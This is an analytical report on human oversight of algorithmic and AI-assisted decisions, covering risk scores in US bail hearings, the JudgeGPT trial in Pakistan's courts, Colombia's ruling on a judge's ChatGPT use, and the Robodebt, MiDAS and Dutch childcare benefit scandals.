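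Fear of blame could make officials more likely to follow the tool's advice to detain or its advice to release. An official who releases somebody against the tool's advice has no excuse if that person commits a violent crime, while an official who wrongly locks somebody up rarely hears about it. In Dane County, the score removed about 15% of the commissioner's disagreements with bail recommendations and 23% of disagreements with release recommendations. Agreement rose by eight percentage points for bail and three for release, which looks like fear of blame for releasing people, but the commissioner already agreed with 85% of release recommendations, so agreement there had less room to rise. The hearing before Commissioner Asmus suggests why the score had this effect on release, since an official who wants to let someone go can use a low score to justify the decision.

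Job security probably matters too, though none of these studies tested it. A judge can usually reject a score without asking permission, but a junior official takes a personal risk each time she departs from the tool if her manager reviews those decisions or she is on a temporary contract. This may matter a great deal when a tool moves between countries, since the same score could go to an independent judge in one and a clerk in the other.

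### Is there over-reliance, and would the finding travel?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance by judges. They think this should reassure legal scholars such as Hannah Ruschemeier and Lukas Hondrich, who have written about automation bias in public administration. The conclusion is fair for American judges and the risk scores they have used so far. The Dane County trial is strong evidence for it, and the studies from Virginia and Kentucky also support it.

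The court evidence is a weaker reason to stop worrying about automation bias. The evidence that reliance fades over time comes from Virginia alone. None of the court studies looked at how judges respond to advice that somebody knew to be wrong, and an average over mostly ordinary cases can hide the bias. Most importantly, the review and Ruschemeier and Hondrich could both be right, because they largely discuss different people. The review covers judges, while Ruschemeier and Hondrich are concerned with officials in government offices, such as those who decide on welfare or prison leave.

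According to the review, nearly all the good studies come from the United States, and its search mainly covered work in English. An American bail judge hears from two opposing lawyers and is used to deciding alone. Many people who receive a borrowed tool work from a written file, and some work for the organisation that bought it. They could agree with the tool much more often than the American figures suggest, so the finding that judges do not over-rely on scores may not hold in other legal systems.

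The result may not even hold for Dane County after the trial. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that seeing a score in only half of the cases changes how people treat it. Someone who wants to be consistent may ignore the score because it is missing from the other half. In their models, a judge may also stop responding if the tool rates too many people as high risk, and may lose trust after seeing it make mistakes. They state that only one judge took part in the trial, although the county's own reports refer to commissioners in the plural. Either way, the result may partly reflect the habits of very few people.

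On 3 January 2020, four years before the final results came out, Dane County began printing the score for all eligible people in custody (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*). Its method would still be worth importing, perhaps more than its tool. A court or agency that adopts foreign software could show the result only for even case numbers during the first year, at almost no cost. To test for automation bias directly, it could give officials copies of closed files, some with deliberately wrong scores, and count how many of the errors they catch.

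### A reviewer who makes the procedure look fair

People affected by a decision may not object when the human reviewer fails to check the tool's recommendation carefully. In two experiments reported in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), 7,651 participants in total rated the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. They rated the algorithm as less fair than the human. Adding a human reviewer removed the difference, even when the reviewer barely looked at the case.

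The effect was complete among white and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals. NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, which announced a seminar on an earlier version of the research, reports that the researchers varied whether the human's review was brief or thorough. Participants apparently cared much more that a person took part than about what the person did.

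Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal reviewer makes a flawed automated process look legitimate. The lender's clerk who presses "confirm" on every refusal might then persuade applicants that somebody had considered their case, as well as taking the refusals outside the rules on solely automated decisions. The participants were rating other people's cases, and a person who has just lost a loan or gone to jail may be harder to satisfy. But if the effect holds for them, weak human review would reduce complaints without reducing errors, and an agency that judged its tool by complaints would conclude that the safeguard was working.

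## What changes when courts adopt a chatbot?

In Dane County, the risk score reached the courtroom as a printout, so a clerk could control who saw it. Nobody has that control over a chatbot, because a judge in any country can open ChatGPT on a phone, describe a case and ask what the law requires. The judge can do this without the court buying the tool, testing it on local cases or recording its use in the case file. In a UNESCO survey published in 2024, 44% of judges, prosecutors and other legal professionals had already used such tools for work, but only 9% said their organisations had given them guidelines or training.

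*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) describes an experiment that gave some of Pakistan's trial judges a purpose-built chatbot and withheld it from others. In a later survey, 55% of the judges without it said they used generative AI in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. A detection program classed about 15% of the text in that group's judgments as AI-written, although such programs make mistakes.

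### What is left to check

Several safeguards for risk scores don't work for chatbots. A chatbot's paragraph about the law of bail contains no prediction to validate and no weighted factors to explain. Without a recommendation on record, nobody can calculate an override rate. A public register won't list a chatbot that no agency has adopted. The right against solely automated decisions almost never applies, because a judge signs the ruling.

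Anyone can still look up the sources, though, and this check matters more with a chatbot than with a score. A language model writes references as it writes other text, by continuing it plausibly, so it can produce a case name, court and year that look right but belong to no case. Looking up a reference takes a few minutes, but the parties also need to be told when a judge used a chatbot, because otherwise they have little reason to suspect that a reference is invented.

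Judges must also still give reasons, and a higher court can test whether those reasons support the result, whoever wrote them. But the reasons are now weaker evidence that the judge considered the case. Writing four pages on why a tenant must leave used to take a judge some hours of thinking about the tenant, whereas a chatbot can write four plausible pages for either side in seconds.

### A chatbot for Pakistan's trial courts

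Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and its trial courts had about 1.9 million cases pending in 2024. Mehmood and colleagues built their chatbot, JudgeGPT, with the country's Federal Judicial Academy, which trains judges. It runs on GPT-4 models, which OpenAI has since replaced with much stronger ones.

JudgeGPT searches a legal database before it answers. The researchers cut 129,235 Pakistani documents (128,292 judgments and 943 statutes) into pieces of roughly 750 words. When a judge asks a question, the program turns it into search terms, picks the ten pieces whose words match best and sends them to the model with the question. Hidden instructions tell the model to cite only the cases it has received. The judge can open the answer's footnotes to read the sources.

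This makes checking much easier than with an ordinary chatbot, but checking is still necessary. The search matches words, so it can miss a leading case that uses different ones, and the model then relies more on what it learned in its original training. A footnote shows only that a source exists, so the judge still has to read the source to learn whether it supports the sentence.

The 1,559 judges who took part were volunteers, about half of the country's trial judges. The researchers assigned them at random to three groups.

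| Group | Judges | Course | Extra logins per judge | Extra prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT, targeted training | 1,197 | How to use the tool and where it fails | 56 | 212 |
| JudgeGPT, general training | 180 | Technology and law | 10 | 25 |
| No JudgeGPT | 182 | Technology and law | – | – |

The targeted course had six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, with homework and a final project. Judges practised legal research, summarising and drafting, and had to check the chatbot's answers against the sources. Many of them had JudgeGPT for longer than the judges with general training, which inflates the difference in the table. A fairer comparison counts weeks from when each judge got access. By week 40, judges with targeted training had sent more than 200 prompts each, and those with general training had sent fewer than 50.

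Fewer judges kept using the chatbot than that comparison suggests. The number who logged in at least once a month peaked at 692 in March 2025, while the last courses were running, and fell to 234 in May 2026, out of 1,531 accounts. Some judges may have moved to newer general chatbots, where researchers cannot see what they ask.

### How solid is the gain in speed?

Mehmood and colleagues found that districts where they had trained a larger share of judges closed more cases. They trained the judges in March 2024 and compared court output that year with 2021 to 2023 across 118 districts. Training every judge in a district, rather than none, would add an estimated 9,239 closed cases a year. In the median district, about 20% of judges were trained, which implies 1,848 extra cases, or 6.3% of the average district's 29,200.

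This result is much less certain than the one about use, because it does not compare the three groups in the table. The judges without JudgeGPT started their course in February 2025, after the court records end. Since judges volunteered, a district's share of trained judges depends partly on how many signed up, which the random draw does not control. A district with a reforming senior judge could easily have had both more volunteers and faster courts. The researchers checked for this and found no clear differences between districts beforehand.

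Pakistan's lower courts closed 4.96 million cases in 2024, 50% more than in 2023, and the number of criminal cases they closed rose by 82%. The method removes any part of that increase that all districts shared. But if another reform caused the increase and reached some districts more than others, part of that reform's effect could be mistaken for an effect of JudgeGPT.

The size of the estimate is hard to believe as well. The researchers calculate that it implies about 462 extra closed cases per trained judge per year. Yet these judges sent a little over 200 prompts each in their first forty weeks, so each prompt would have to produce about two extra closed cases. That could happen if a judge used JudgeGPT to write a template for routine orders and then reused it. A table of summary statistics also gives the highest share of trained judges in a district as 48, but a share cannot exceed 1.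 This may be a labelling mistake, but the whole result depends on this variable.

At median exposure, appeals fell by about 0.17 per 1,000 closed cases, from an average of 19.35, but the drop is not statistically significant under the strictest corrections. Because the courts closed more cases, the average district would still have had about 30 more appeals in total. These are appeals within the district courts, and it will take years to see whether the High Courts reverse more rulings. Appeals are also an indirect measure of quality, since people appeal when they have lost and can afford to go on, and someone who lost because of an invented precedent may never find out.

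### Which opinion reads better?

The researchers also assessed the writing in about 4,000 of the judges' own judgments, which the judges had submitted during the courses. Some dated from before the training and some from after. A language model, GPT-5-mini, compared pairs by the same judge for clarity, presentation of the facts and legal reasoning, and was not told which came first. It rated the later judgment higher in about 59% of pairs from judges with targeted training and 42% of pairs from judges without JudgeGPT, a difference that is only weakly significant. Length, readability and scores for gender or religious bias did not change.

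To test the model's verdicts, two Pakistani lawyers independently rated the same 90 pairs. They agreed with each other on which judgment was better 73% of the time and with the model 70.6% of the time, not counting ties. Guessing would give 50%. The model therefore does about as well as a second lawyer, though lawyers themselves often disagree. This comparison can't rule out bias, since a GPT model may favor prose that another GPT model helped to write. More importantly, none of the measure's criteria requires anyone to look up the cited cases, so a fluent judgment that cites a false precedent could score higher than a clumsy one whose precedents are real.

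Mehmood and colleagues do not count false citations in either JudgeGPT's answers or the judgments. They could do so fairly easily, because they have already counted the references to statutes and precedents in the judgments and have a database of 129,235 documents in which to look those references up. Checking a few hundred judgments from each group would show whether judges who had learned to verify sources actually did.

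The researchers also do not report that anyone told litigants about the tool. The judges gave informed consent, but the ethics appendix treats litigants as non-participants, whom the researchers protected by measuring quality and bias afterwards. The appendix includes a warning that access to AI without targeted training may lower the quality of judgments, but the results show no such decline, and it is unclear which statement is out of date.

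### Moving judges away from open questions

JudgeGPT recorded what judges asked. On average, 40% of a judge's conversations contained an open legal question, such as the time limit for a type of application. Judges asked it to improve text they had already written in 17% of conversations, to write new text in 15%, and to find cases or statutes in 12%. In 8%, they asked how to decide the case. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over their father's business and asked "what should be the fate of case?"

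Targeted training moved judges towards improving and summarising text, and away from open questions. The course had warned them that questions not tied to a particular law or precedent are especially likely to produce invented answers. Edits are also easier to check. A judge who asks for a shorter version of her own paragraph can compare it with the original in a minute. If she asks for a time limit, she has to find the statute to check the answer, which is the work she wanted to avoid. The training therefore made human review more realistic by steering judges to tasks where a busy person would do it. Automation bias is probably just as strong with a chatbot as with a score, but it does less damage when the error is easy to see.

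The training did not stop judges from delegating decisions to JudgeGPT. About a fifth of all prompts asked it to choose the outcome, supply the reasoning or write the ruling with little direction. If that share held for all 135,021 conversations up to May 2026, about 27,000 made such requests. Trained judges more often made the decision first, then had the tool write it up, but the researchers do not report how far delegation fell, if it did. They classified only the prompts, not the replies, so it is unknown how often judges followed the answers.

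### ChatGPT's answers in a Colombian ruling

In January 2023, a Colombian appeal judge ruled on a tutela for a boy with autism in Cartagena whose mother could not afford the fees his health insurer charged for therapy. The judge upheld a lower judge's order that the insurer waive the fees and pay for transport. He announced that he would use ChatGPT to extend his arguments, and copied four questions and its answers into the ruling. He asked whether the boy was exempt from the fees, whether judges should grant such tutelas, whether the fees were a barrier to health care, and whether the Constitutional Court had decided similar cases favourably. ChatGPT answered yes to nearly all of these.

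The Constitutional Court's selection chamber at first passed over the case, but two justices and the Ombudsman used their power to request reconsideration because of the chatbot. The Court took the judge's statement, put his questions to ChatGPT, and decided in T-323 that he had used the tool improperly but that his ruling was valid. It accepted that he had chosen the outcome before he consulted ChatGPT, because he said so and his ruling sets out the law, the precedent and the solution before the questions appear.

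The order of the paragraphs is weak evidence, because a judge who asked ChatGPT first could have arranged them the same way. The timestamps in this judge's ChatGPT account would be better evidence. The outcome was probably right, since the Court agreed that the boy was exempt. But ChatGPT had attributed the exemption to Law 1753 of 2015, a four-year national development plan, while the Court relied on two other laws and a decree. The judge had promised to verify ChatGPT's answers, but he copied this one into his ruling.

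The Court also found a gap in the protection that was unrelated to ChatGPT. The lower courts had ordered transport only to therapy sessions, so the boy had none to specialist appointments. The judge's four questions did not concern transport.

T-323 requires judges who use AI to tell the parties, explain why they are competent to use it, describe its limits, justify the need for it, and disclose the information they took from it and its place in the decision. They must also verify that the information is real and fits the case, and keep personal data out of outside systems. The Cartagena judge fully met only the privacy duty.

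Judges can't meet some of these duties when they use ChatGPT. The ruling says they should avoid "black box" systems, whose workings nobody can follow, and make sure that a system's training data are recent and relevant to Colombia. A judge can't confirm that ChatGPT meets either condition, so the ruling, taken literally, forbids its use, even though the Court plainly expects judges to use it.

The most practical part of the Court's guidance lets judges ask a general chatbot to describe things, such as what autism is or where to look for case law, but not how to resolve a case. By that standard, asking whether such tutelas should be granted was inadmissible. The Court's limit keeps the decision with the judge, whereas the Pakistani course taught judges to prefer what they can easily check. Judges need both limits, because Colombia permits them to ask a chatbot for relevant precedents, a task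 in which it is likely to invent some.

The Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024), which administers Colombia's courts, later sent the ruling to all judicial staff, as the Court had ordered.

### Who found the errors in the United States

The judge in Cartagena came under review because he had been open about using a chatbot. Two US federal judges had not disclosed any chatbot use when they had to withdraw rulings in July 2025. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had refused to dismiss a lawsuit by shareholders of the drug company CorMedix. A company lawyer wrote to him that his opinion misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and contained quotations that did not appear in them. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order named parties who were not in the case and cited sworn statements that were not in the file.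 After the state's lawyers pointed this out, he replaced the order, at first calling the mistakes clerical.

Both judges gave a fuller account in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley, who published them in October 2025. A law student interning for Neals had used ChatGPT, against the judge's policy. In Mississippi, a law clerk had used Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web. Both drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

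In each case, lawyers for the side that had just lost found the errors. They had a motive to read every line, a paying client, and access to databases that show whether a quotation is real. Many litigants have none of these. In the Pakistani trial, the average judge decided about 115 cases a month, and a family fighting an eviction is unlikely to have a lawyer who looks up each precedent. The errors that surface are therefore mostly those that hurt well-represented parties, and nobody can estimate how many go unnoticed from the number of withdrawn rulings.

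Disclosing that a clerk used a chatbot would help weaker litigants more than strong ones, because a lawyer with only an hour to spare would know to spend it checking the chatbot's work. Disclosure also gives the judge an incentive to check that work before signing. But judges who disclose attract scrutiny that others usually escape, as the Cartagena judge discovered, so a duty to disclose needs some way to detect undisclosed use.

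### Rules written in response

Pakistan's Supreme Court addressed chatbots in a rent dispute. It named ChatGPT and DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, as tools that can increase judges' capacity but cannot replace their reasoning, discretion and empathy (The News, *Supreme Court issues landmark ruling on AI regulation in legal system*). In the case note *Ishfaq Ahmed v. Mushtaq Ahmed*, Jamali (2025), a civil judge in Sindh, treats the ruling as clearing the way for AI in the country's courts. The Court recommended that two judicial bodies write guidelines with "clear boundaries" (Malik, 2025, *SC seeks AI use to enhance efficiency*). Those guidelines followed in 2026 and set out which uses are permissible (Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, *AI integration in Pakistan's criminal justice system*).

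Justice Mansoor Ali Shah, who wrote the ruling calling for limits on JudgeGPT, had also backed the tool, and its developers thank him for his guidance and support. His backing helps explain why Pakistan paired its rules with a tool and a course, which Colombia's Court could only order others to provide. In an earlier judgment, from 2024, the Supreme Court had told judges who use JudgeGPT to verify its references.

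International bodies have mostly repeated these principles. Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, argued in a July 2025 report to the General Assembly that judges should remain responsible for AI in courts and that its use should come with training. She also singled out the JudgeGPT trial as important, a year before its results appeared. UNESCO's December 2025 guidelines for courts and tribunals list fifteen principles, including accuracy, transparency and human oversight. The guidelines are not binding, but a country without its own rules could easily copy them.

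American rules are more cautious about delegation than about disclosure. Interim guidance issued to the federal courts in July 2025 warns judges against delegating core functions such as deciding cases. Under California's standards, judges should take reasonable steps to verify AI output and consider whether to disclose it. SB 574, a bill the state Senate passed in January 2026, is stricter, but it covers arbitrators, the private decision-makers whom parties choose instead of a court. It would forbid arbitrators to delegate any part of a decision to generative AI and require them to tell the parties before relying on AI-generated information from outside the record.

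Brazil bans some uses of AI in court, such as predicting reoffending from personality traits, and requires safeguards for others that count as high-risk, according to *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), an article that shares its name with the Pakistani tool but covers other countries. Brazilian courts are also building their own generative systems. A court that runs its own system holds the record of who asked what and when, which no rule about ChatGPT can give it.

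In Colombia, a litigant who proves that a judge concealed their use of a chatbot has proved a breach of duty, but after T-323 the ruling probably stands unless the chatbot also made the decision. The evidence for that is in the judge's private chatbot account. If courts required judges and clerks to save each conversation to the case file, an appeal court could see whether the judge consulted the chatbot before deciding.

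## Do appeals correct errors made at scale?

Even if an appeal court could read a judge's saved chatbot conversations, it would correct only the cases that somebody brought to it. That limit matters most when software repeats one mistake thousands of times. Australia, the US state of Michigan and the Netherlands each used software to find people who had received benefits they were not entitled to. Each wrongly demanded money from a great many people, even though its written rules provided an appeal process that looked sound.

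### From 2,500 errors to thirty corrections

Suppose an invented agency's program makes 10,000 decisions, and 2,500 of them wrongly tell someone to repay a benefit.

| Step | Share who complete it | People left | Corrections if everyone completed this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency makes a wrong decision | – | 2,500 | – |
| The person learns of it | 80% | 2,000 | 38 |
| They appeal | 5% | 100 | 600 |
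| They obtain the information they need | 50% | 50 | 60 |
| They win | 60% | 30 | 50 |

Appeals correct 30 of the 2,500 errors, or 1.2%. The last column shows what would happen if the agency fixed one step completely and left the others unchanged. Getting more people to appeal would help far more than fixing any other step. If everyone learned of the decision, and every appellant got the information and won, appeals would still correct only 125 errors, or 5%. Raising the share who appeal from 5% to 10% would double the corrections to 60, while five extra percentage points at any other step would add three at most.

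In practice the steps affect each other. A letter that lists the income figures the program used lets a person spot a mistake, so it should raise both the share of people who appeal and the share who win. But even if everyone who heard of the decision appealed, the agency would correct 600 errors and leave 1,900 in place.

### Australia: defeats that stayed private

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. From July 2015, a scheme later known as Robodebt took a person's pay from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights it covered, and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the figures differed, the person had to explain why. The department charged a debt, usually with a 10% fee, to anyone who did not reply or whose explanation did not satisfy it.

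A hypothetical student shows the flaw in averaging income over a year. She has no job for 13 fortnights and correctly reports no income while she receives benefits. She then leaves benefits and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13, or $26,000 in the year. The program spreads this income over all 26 fortnights and treats her as having failed to report $1,000 in each fortnight on benefits. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight, she appears to have been overpaid $450 in each of those 13 fortnights. The department demands $5,850 plus a $585 fee, although she owes nothing.

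Murphy (2021), the judge who approved a later settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, found that at least $1.763 billion in unlawful debts had been claimed from about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them paid a total of $751 million.

People with Robodebt debts could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which had two levels. At the first, hearings were private, the department did not attend, and the tribunal did not publish its decisions. Kyrou (2024), the tribunal's president, reports in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that between 2016 and 2022 the first level made 431 decisions that questioned the use of averaging and about 114 that accepted it. The tribunal therefore questioned the method in 79% of the decisions that dealt with it. Even if each of the 431 decisions had completely cleared a different person, they would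 have helped only about one in every thousand people with an unlawful debt. The total number of appeals is unknown, and the department dropped or reduced some debts itself, so the true share of corrections was higher.

The 431 decisions could have stopped the scheme if the department had treated them as a warning. In March 2017 a tribunal member, the law professor Terry Carney, asked the department to address questions of law and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend and left two of his questions unanswered. He decided that averaged tax data could not prove a debt, and told the department to recalculate using fortnightly pay records. The department's lawyers saw no grounds for an appeal. They did not mention the ruling to the tribunal in later cases, so each new claimant had to win the same argument separately.

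The department had good reason not to appeal its losses, because a case at the second level would normally have led to a published decision, while an unpublished first-level loss affected only one debt. In May 2018 an official advised against challenging another loss because that would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The first-level rulings did not bind other tribunal members, and some members accepted averaging, so the department felt free to continue using it.

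The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, also missed the chance to stop it. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not fit the law. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), a guide to the public inquiry's findings, describes how officials withheld that advice from the Ombudsman in 2017, then supplied it with a false explanation. Ministers and officials later cited the Ombudsman's report to defend the scheme. In 2019 the Ombudsman removed a section on legality from a second report after the department's head objected to it.

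It took lawsuits to end the scheme. A woman named Masterton sued in the Federal Court on 4 February 2019, and five days later the department recalculated her debt. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary, the inquiry concluded that the department wanted to avoid a ruling on the central question. Deanna Amato sued in June. By October the department had received advice, based on an opinion from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, that it had no arguable defence to her claim. On 19 November 2019, 32 months after Carney's decision, the minister announced that the department would no longer raise debts from averaging alone.

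### Michigan: an accusation in an unread account

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 and used it to accuse people of fraud as well as overpayment. The program checked claims against employers' records for mismatches, and sometimes spread a quarter's wages evenly over the weeks, a mistake Robodebt later made with annual pay. It then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that people had stopped opening when their benefits ended. If nobody answered within about ten days, the program could rule on its own that the person had committed fraud. The person then owed the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times as much, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

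The agency later reviewed 22,427 findings that the program had made without human involvement and reversed about 93% of them. Including cases in which staff had some role, about 40,000 people faced false accusations.

Anyone accused had 30 days to appeal to an administrative law judge, but the notices went to the same accounts or to old addresses, so many people first heard of the accusation after the deadline, when money was taken from their pay. The share of people in Michigan who learned of the decision in time was probably much lower than the 80% in the invented example. Those who reached a hearing had a good chance, because the judge could examine the evidence afresh and the agency's file often held little beyond a data mismatch and an unanswered questionnaire. The state does not appear to have published how many people reached a hearing.

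Someone who missed the deadline had to show good cause for a late appeal, which could itself be disputed. Lillian Scott, whom the agency accused of fraud, argued that its notices had not told her enough to defend herself. Her case reached a county court in 2018. Five years later, in May 2023, judges were still divided over whether she could reopen it and appeal at all (Michigan Court of Appeals, *Scott v Dep't of Labor & Economic Opportunity/Unemployment Ins Agency*, 2023, dissent).

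Claimants sued in federal court in spring 2015, and that summer the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings. It had made them for less than two years, and Michigan was the quickest of the three to stop. Repayment took longer because the agency had to re-examine old cases and much of that work came after a 2017 settlement.

### The Netherlands: a top court that agreed with the tax office

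Software played a smaller part in the Dutch childcare benefits affair. The tax office used a risk model to choose which claims to check, and for years one factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The worst harm came afterwards, from a legal rule. If parents could not account for a small part of their childcare costs, the office demanded the whole year's allowance back, which could be tens of thousands of euros. The government has since recognised about 40,000 parents as victims.

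Parents could object to the tax office, then appeal to a district court and finally to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court. The judges were independent, but for years they agreed with the tax office that the law required full repayment. Bert Marseille, a professor of public administration, disputes that reading in DutchNews' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021). He says the law did not oblige the office to reclaim everything, so the courts did not have to approve full repayment.

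Once the highest court has ruled against claimants on a legal point, better letters and more legal aid change very little. If people appealing the hypothetical agency's decisions won 2% of the time instead of 60%, appeals would correct one error out of 2,500.

The judges also depended on the tax office's file, and parents often could not find out which document they had failed to provide. In March 2017, the month of Carney's decision in Australia, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, wrote that the office had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her memo became public only in 2020. The national Ombudsman criticised the treatment of the same group in 2017, but the government regarded it as an isolated case that it had already solved, according to *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), the Dutch House of Representatives' report of a 2020 parliamentary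 inquiry.

The Council of State began to consider whether repayments were proportionate only in 2019, after a few lawyers, members of parliament and journalists had spent years on the affair (Verfassungsblog, 2021). The government resigned over it in January 2021, and the court apologised to parents that year. A second inquiry found that the court had kept approving the all-or-nothing approach even after its disastrous consequences were known, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

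Not everyone thinks the appeal system failed. In the *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021), the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law called the failings "serious and systemic" but thought that the rule-of-law mechanisms had eventually worked. That is a fair judgment on the country, since a court, a parliament and a free press did expose the wrong, but they did so too late to protect any family that lost its home while the courts were still siding with the tax office.

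| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the error | Pay spread evenly over fortnights | Data mismatches and averaged wages, with silence treated as fraud | Full repayment for small faults, after a risk model chose whom to check |
| People | About 433,000 | About 40,000 | About 40,000 |
| Appeal on paper | Internal review, two tribunal levels, Federal Court | Administrative law judge, then higher courts | Objection, district court, Council of State |
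| Known use of it | About 545 first-level decisions on averaging | No published count | No published count |
| What a reviewer could see | The claimant's case, but not earlier rulings on averaging | The agency's thin file and the claimant's evidence | The tax office's file, sometimes incomplete |
| How long it lasted | July 2015 to November 2019 | October 2013 to summer 2015 | Years, until 2019 |
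| What ended it | Two lawsuits and the Solicitor-General's opinion | A federal lawsuit | A change of course by the top court, under outside pressure |
| Why appeals came too late | Losses stayed private and bound nobody | People missed the deadline | The top court backed the agency |

### Can one case correct them all?

The 1.2% in the example would matter much less if a single ruling could cancel every decision with the same fault. The agency would almost certainly lose at least one case, since each of the fifty informed appellants has a 60% chance of winning. But that ruling would help the other 2,499 people only if the agency had to apply it to other cases and reopen its old decisions. Countries differ on whether agencies must do either.

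Class actions come closest to correcting errors at scale, because one court order covers everyone in the group. In 2021 Justice Murphy declared that debts raised solely from averaged tax data were invalid for the whole Robodebt class, so hundreds of thousands of people benefited without arguing their own cases. The settlement cost the government $112 million, including legal costs, mostly as interest on money it had wrongly taken. Williams, McEwan and Carter (2021), in *Robodebt class action settlement proves monetary compensation not an essential ingredient*, reported that almost a third of the roughly 648,000 class members received no payment. In 2025, after the public inquiry had uncovered what officials knew, the government agreed to pay another $475 million.

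The Australian class action repaired damage but did not stop it, since the lawyers filed it on the day the minister announced the end of averaging. Michigan's was slower. Grant Bauserman, a claimant, sued in September 2015, and two others joined him in October to sue on behalf of everyone affected. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2021) argued in a brief that they did not need a right to sue for money because other remedies existed. That argument is weak because their complaint was that the agency had denied them a fair chance to use those remedies. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled for them in July 2022 in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), and later that year the state agreed to pay $20 million.

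Binding precedent corrects errors faster when the precedent itself is right. The Council of State's new approach in 2019 applied to Dutch repayment cases generally, which no Australian tribunal member could have achieved. But the Council's earlier rulings were just as authoritative, and parents kept losing for years because of them. Dutch decisions also normally become final if nobody appeals in time, even if a later ruling shows that they were wrong, so parents with old cases needed a separate compensation scheme. Colombia's Constitutional Court can avoid part of this problem by extending a tutela ruling to others in the same position, though it has to select the case first.

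Precedent also depends on which cases reach the higher courts, and the agency strongly influences that. Australia's department kept its losses at the lowest level of appeal, while Michigan's agency fought some of its losses up to the state's top court. Justia's summary of *Michigan Unemployment Ins. Agy. v. Lucente* covers two such cases, in which the claimants had given inaccurate answers after starting full-time jobs and the court upheld the agency's power to issue fraud findings. A claimant who wants a test case usually has only their own, whereas an agency can pick the ones with the least sympathetic facts from hundreds.

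An ombudsman can examine a whole program without waiting for anyone to appeal, which should make the office well suited to dealing with mass errors. But neither the Australian nor the Dutch Ombudsman could order the government to stop, and officials in both countries used the ombudsman's report to their advantage or set it aside.

Australia has since tried to give successful appeals more effect beyond the individual case. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that review of individual cases "could make no impression" on a failure this large. It recommended a clear path to review, public access to the rules behind automated decisions, and publication of important first-level rulings. A new tribunal replaced the old one in 2024. It must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law, its president must report patterns of error to ministers, and it can compel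 an agency to attend a hearing. A senior panel can take a case that raises a wider issue, and most tribunal members must then take the panel's decision into account in similar cases.

Kyrou believes that these powers would have led the tribunal to confront Robodebt by March 2017. He concedes that the department could have avoided a panel ruling by settling the case, roughly as it tried to do with Masterton. The duty to report patterns is probably the most valuable change, because the department cannot prevent a report by settling with one claimant.

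### What a low appeal rate shows

A shortage of appeals doesn't show that an agency's decisions are right, though agencies like to treat it as a sign that they are. The invented agency also made 7,500 correct decisions. If the people who received those decisions hear about them and appeal at the same rates as the people who were wronged, 300 of them appeal. Together with the 100 appeals from wronged people, that makes 400, or 4% of all decisions. If the only successful appeals are the thirty from wronged people, the agency can announce that 99.7% of its decisions stood, although a quarter of its decisions were wrong.

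At those rates, a program that made no errors would also have produced 400 appeals from 10,000 decisions. In practice, people with a good case probably appeal more often than people without one, so the appeal rate is some evidence of how many decisions are wrong. But it also depends on how clear the letters are, how much money is at stake, and whether anyone nearby can help with the form. For the same reason, the small fall in appeals where more judges had trained on JudgeGPT is weak evidence of better judgments.

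In Australia and Michigan, people's silence helped to produce errors, as well as giving no evidence about whether decisions were correct. About 60% of the people in Robodebt's 2015 pilot did not respond to the department. Under the full scheme, someone who did not respond could end up with an averaged debt. In late 2016 the department defended the scheme by saying that about 80% of its first letters had ended in a debt, and critics called the other 20% its error rate. Neither figure showed how accurate the scheme was, because many of the debts in the 80% existed only because of averaging.

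The tribunal's 79% is no better an estimate of the error rate, because people who go to a tribunal are more likely than others to have payslips, time and a strong case.

A random sample of decisions would give a direct estimate of the error rate. If the invented agency sampled 400 of its 10,000 decisions, about as many as it already handles on appeal, and had staff recalculate each one from payslips and bank records, it would expect to find about 100 errors. That would put the error rate at 25%, give or take about four percentage points. The staff would need evidence that the program had not used, or they would repeat its mistakes. Such a check can also find faults that no affected person could notice, like those that stayed in the Dutch OxRec software for over seven years.

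In 2014, before Robodebt began, Australia's department compared debts calculated by averaging with debts that staff had worked out by hand, and the amounts differed in just over 95% of cases.
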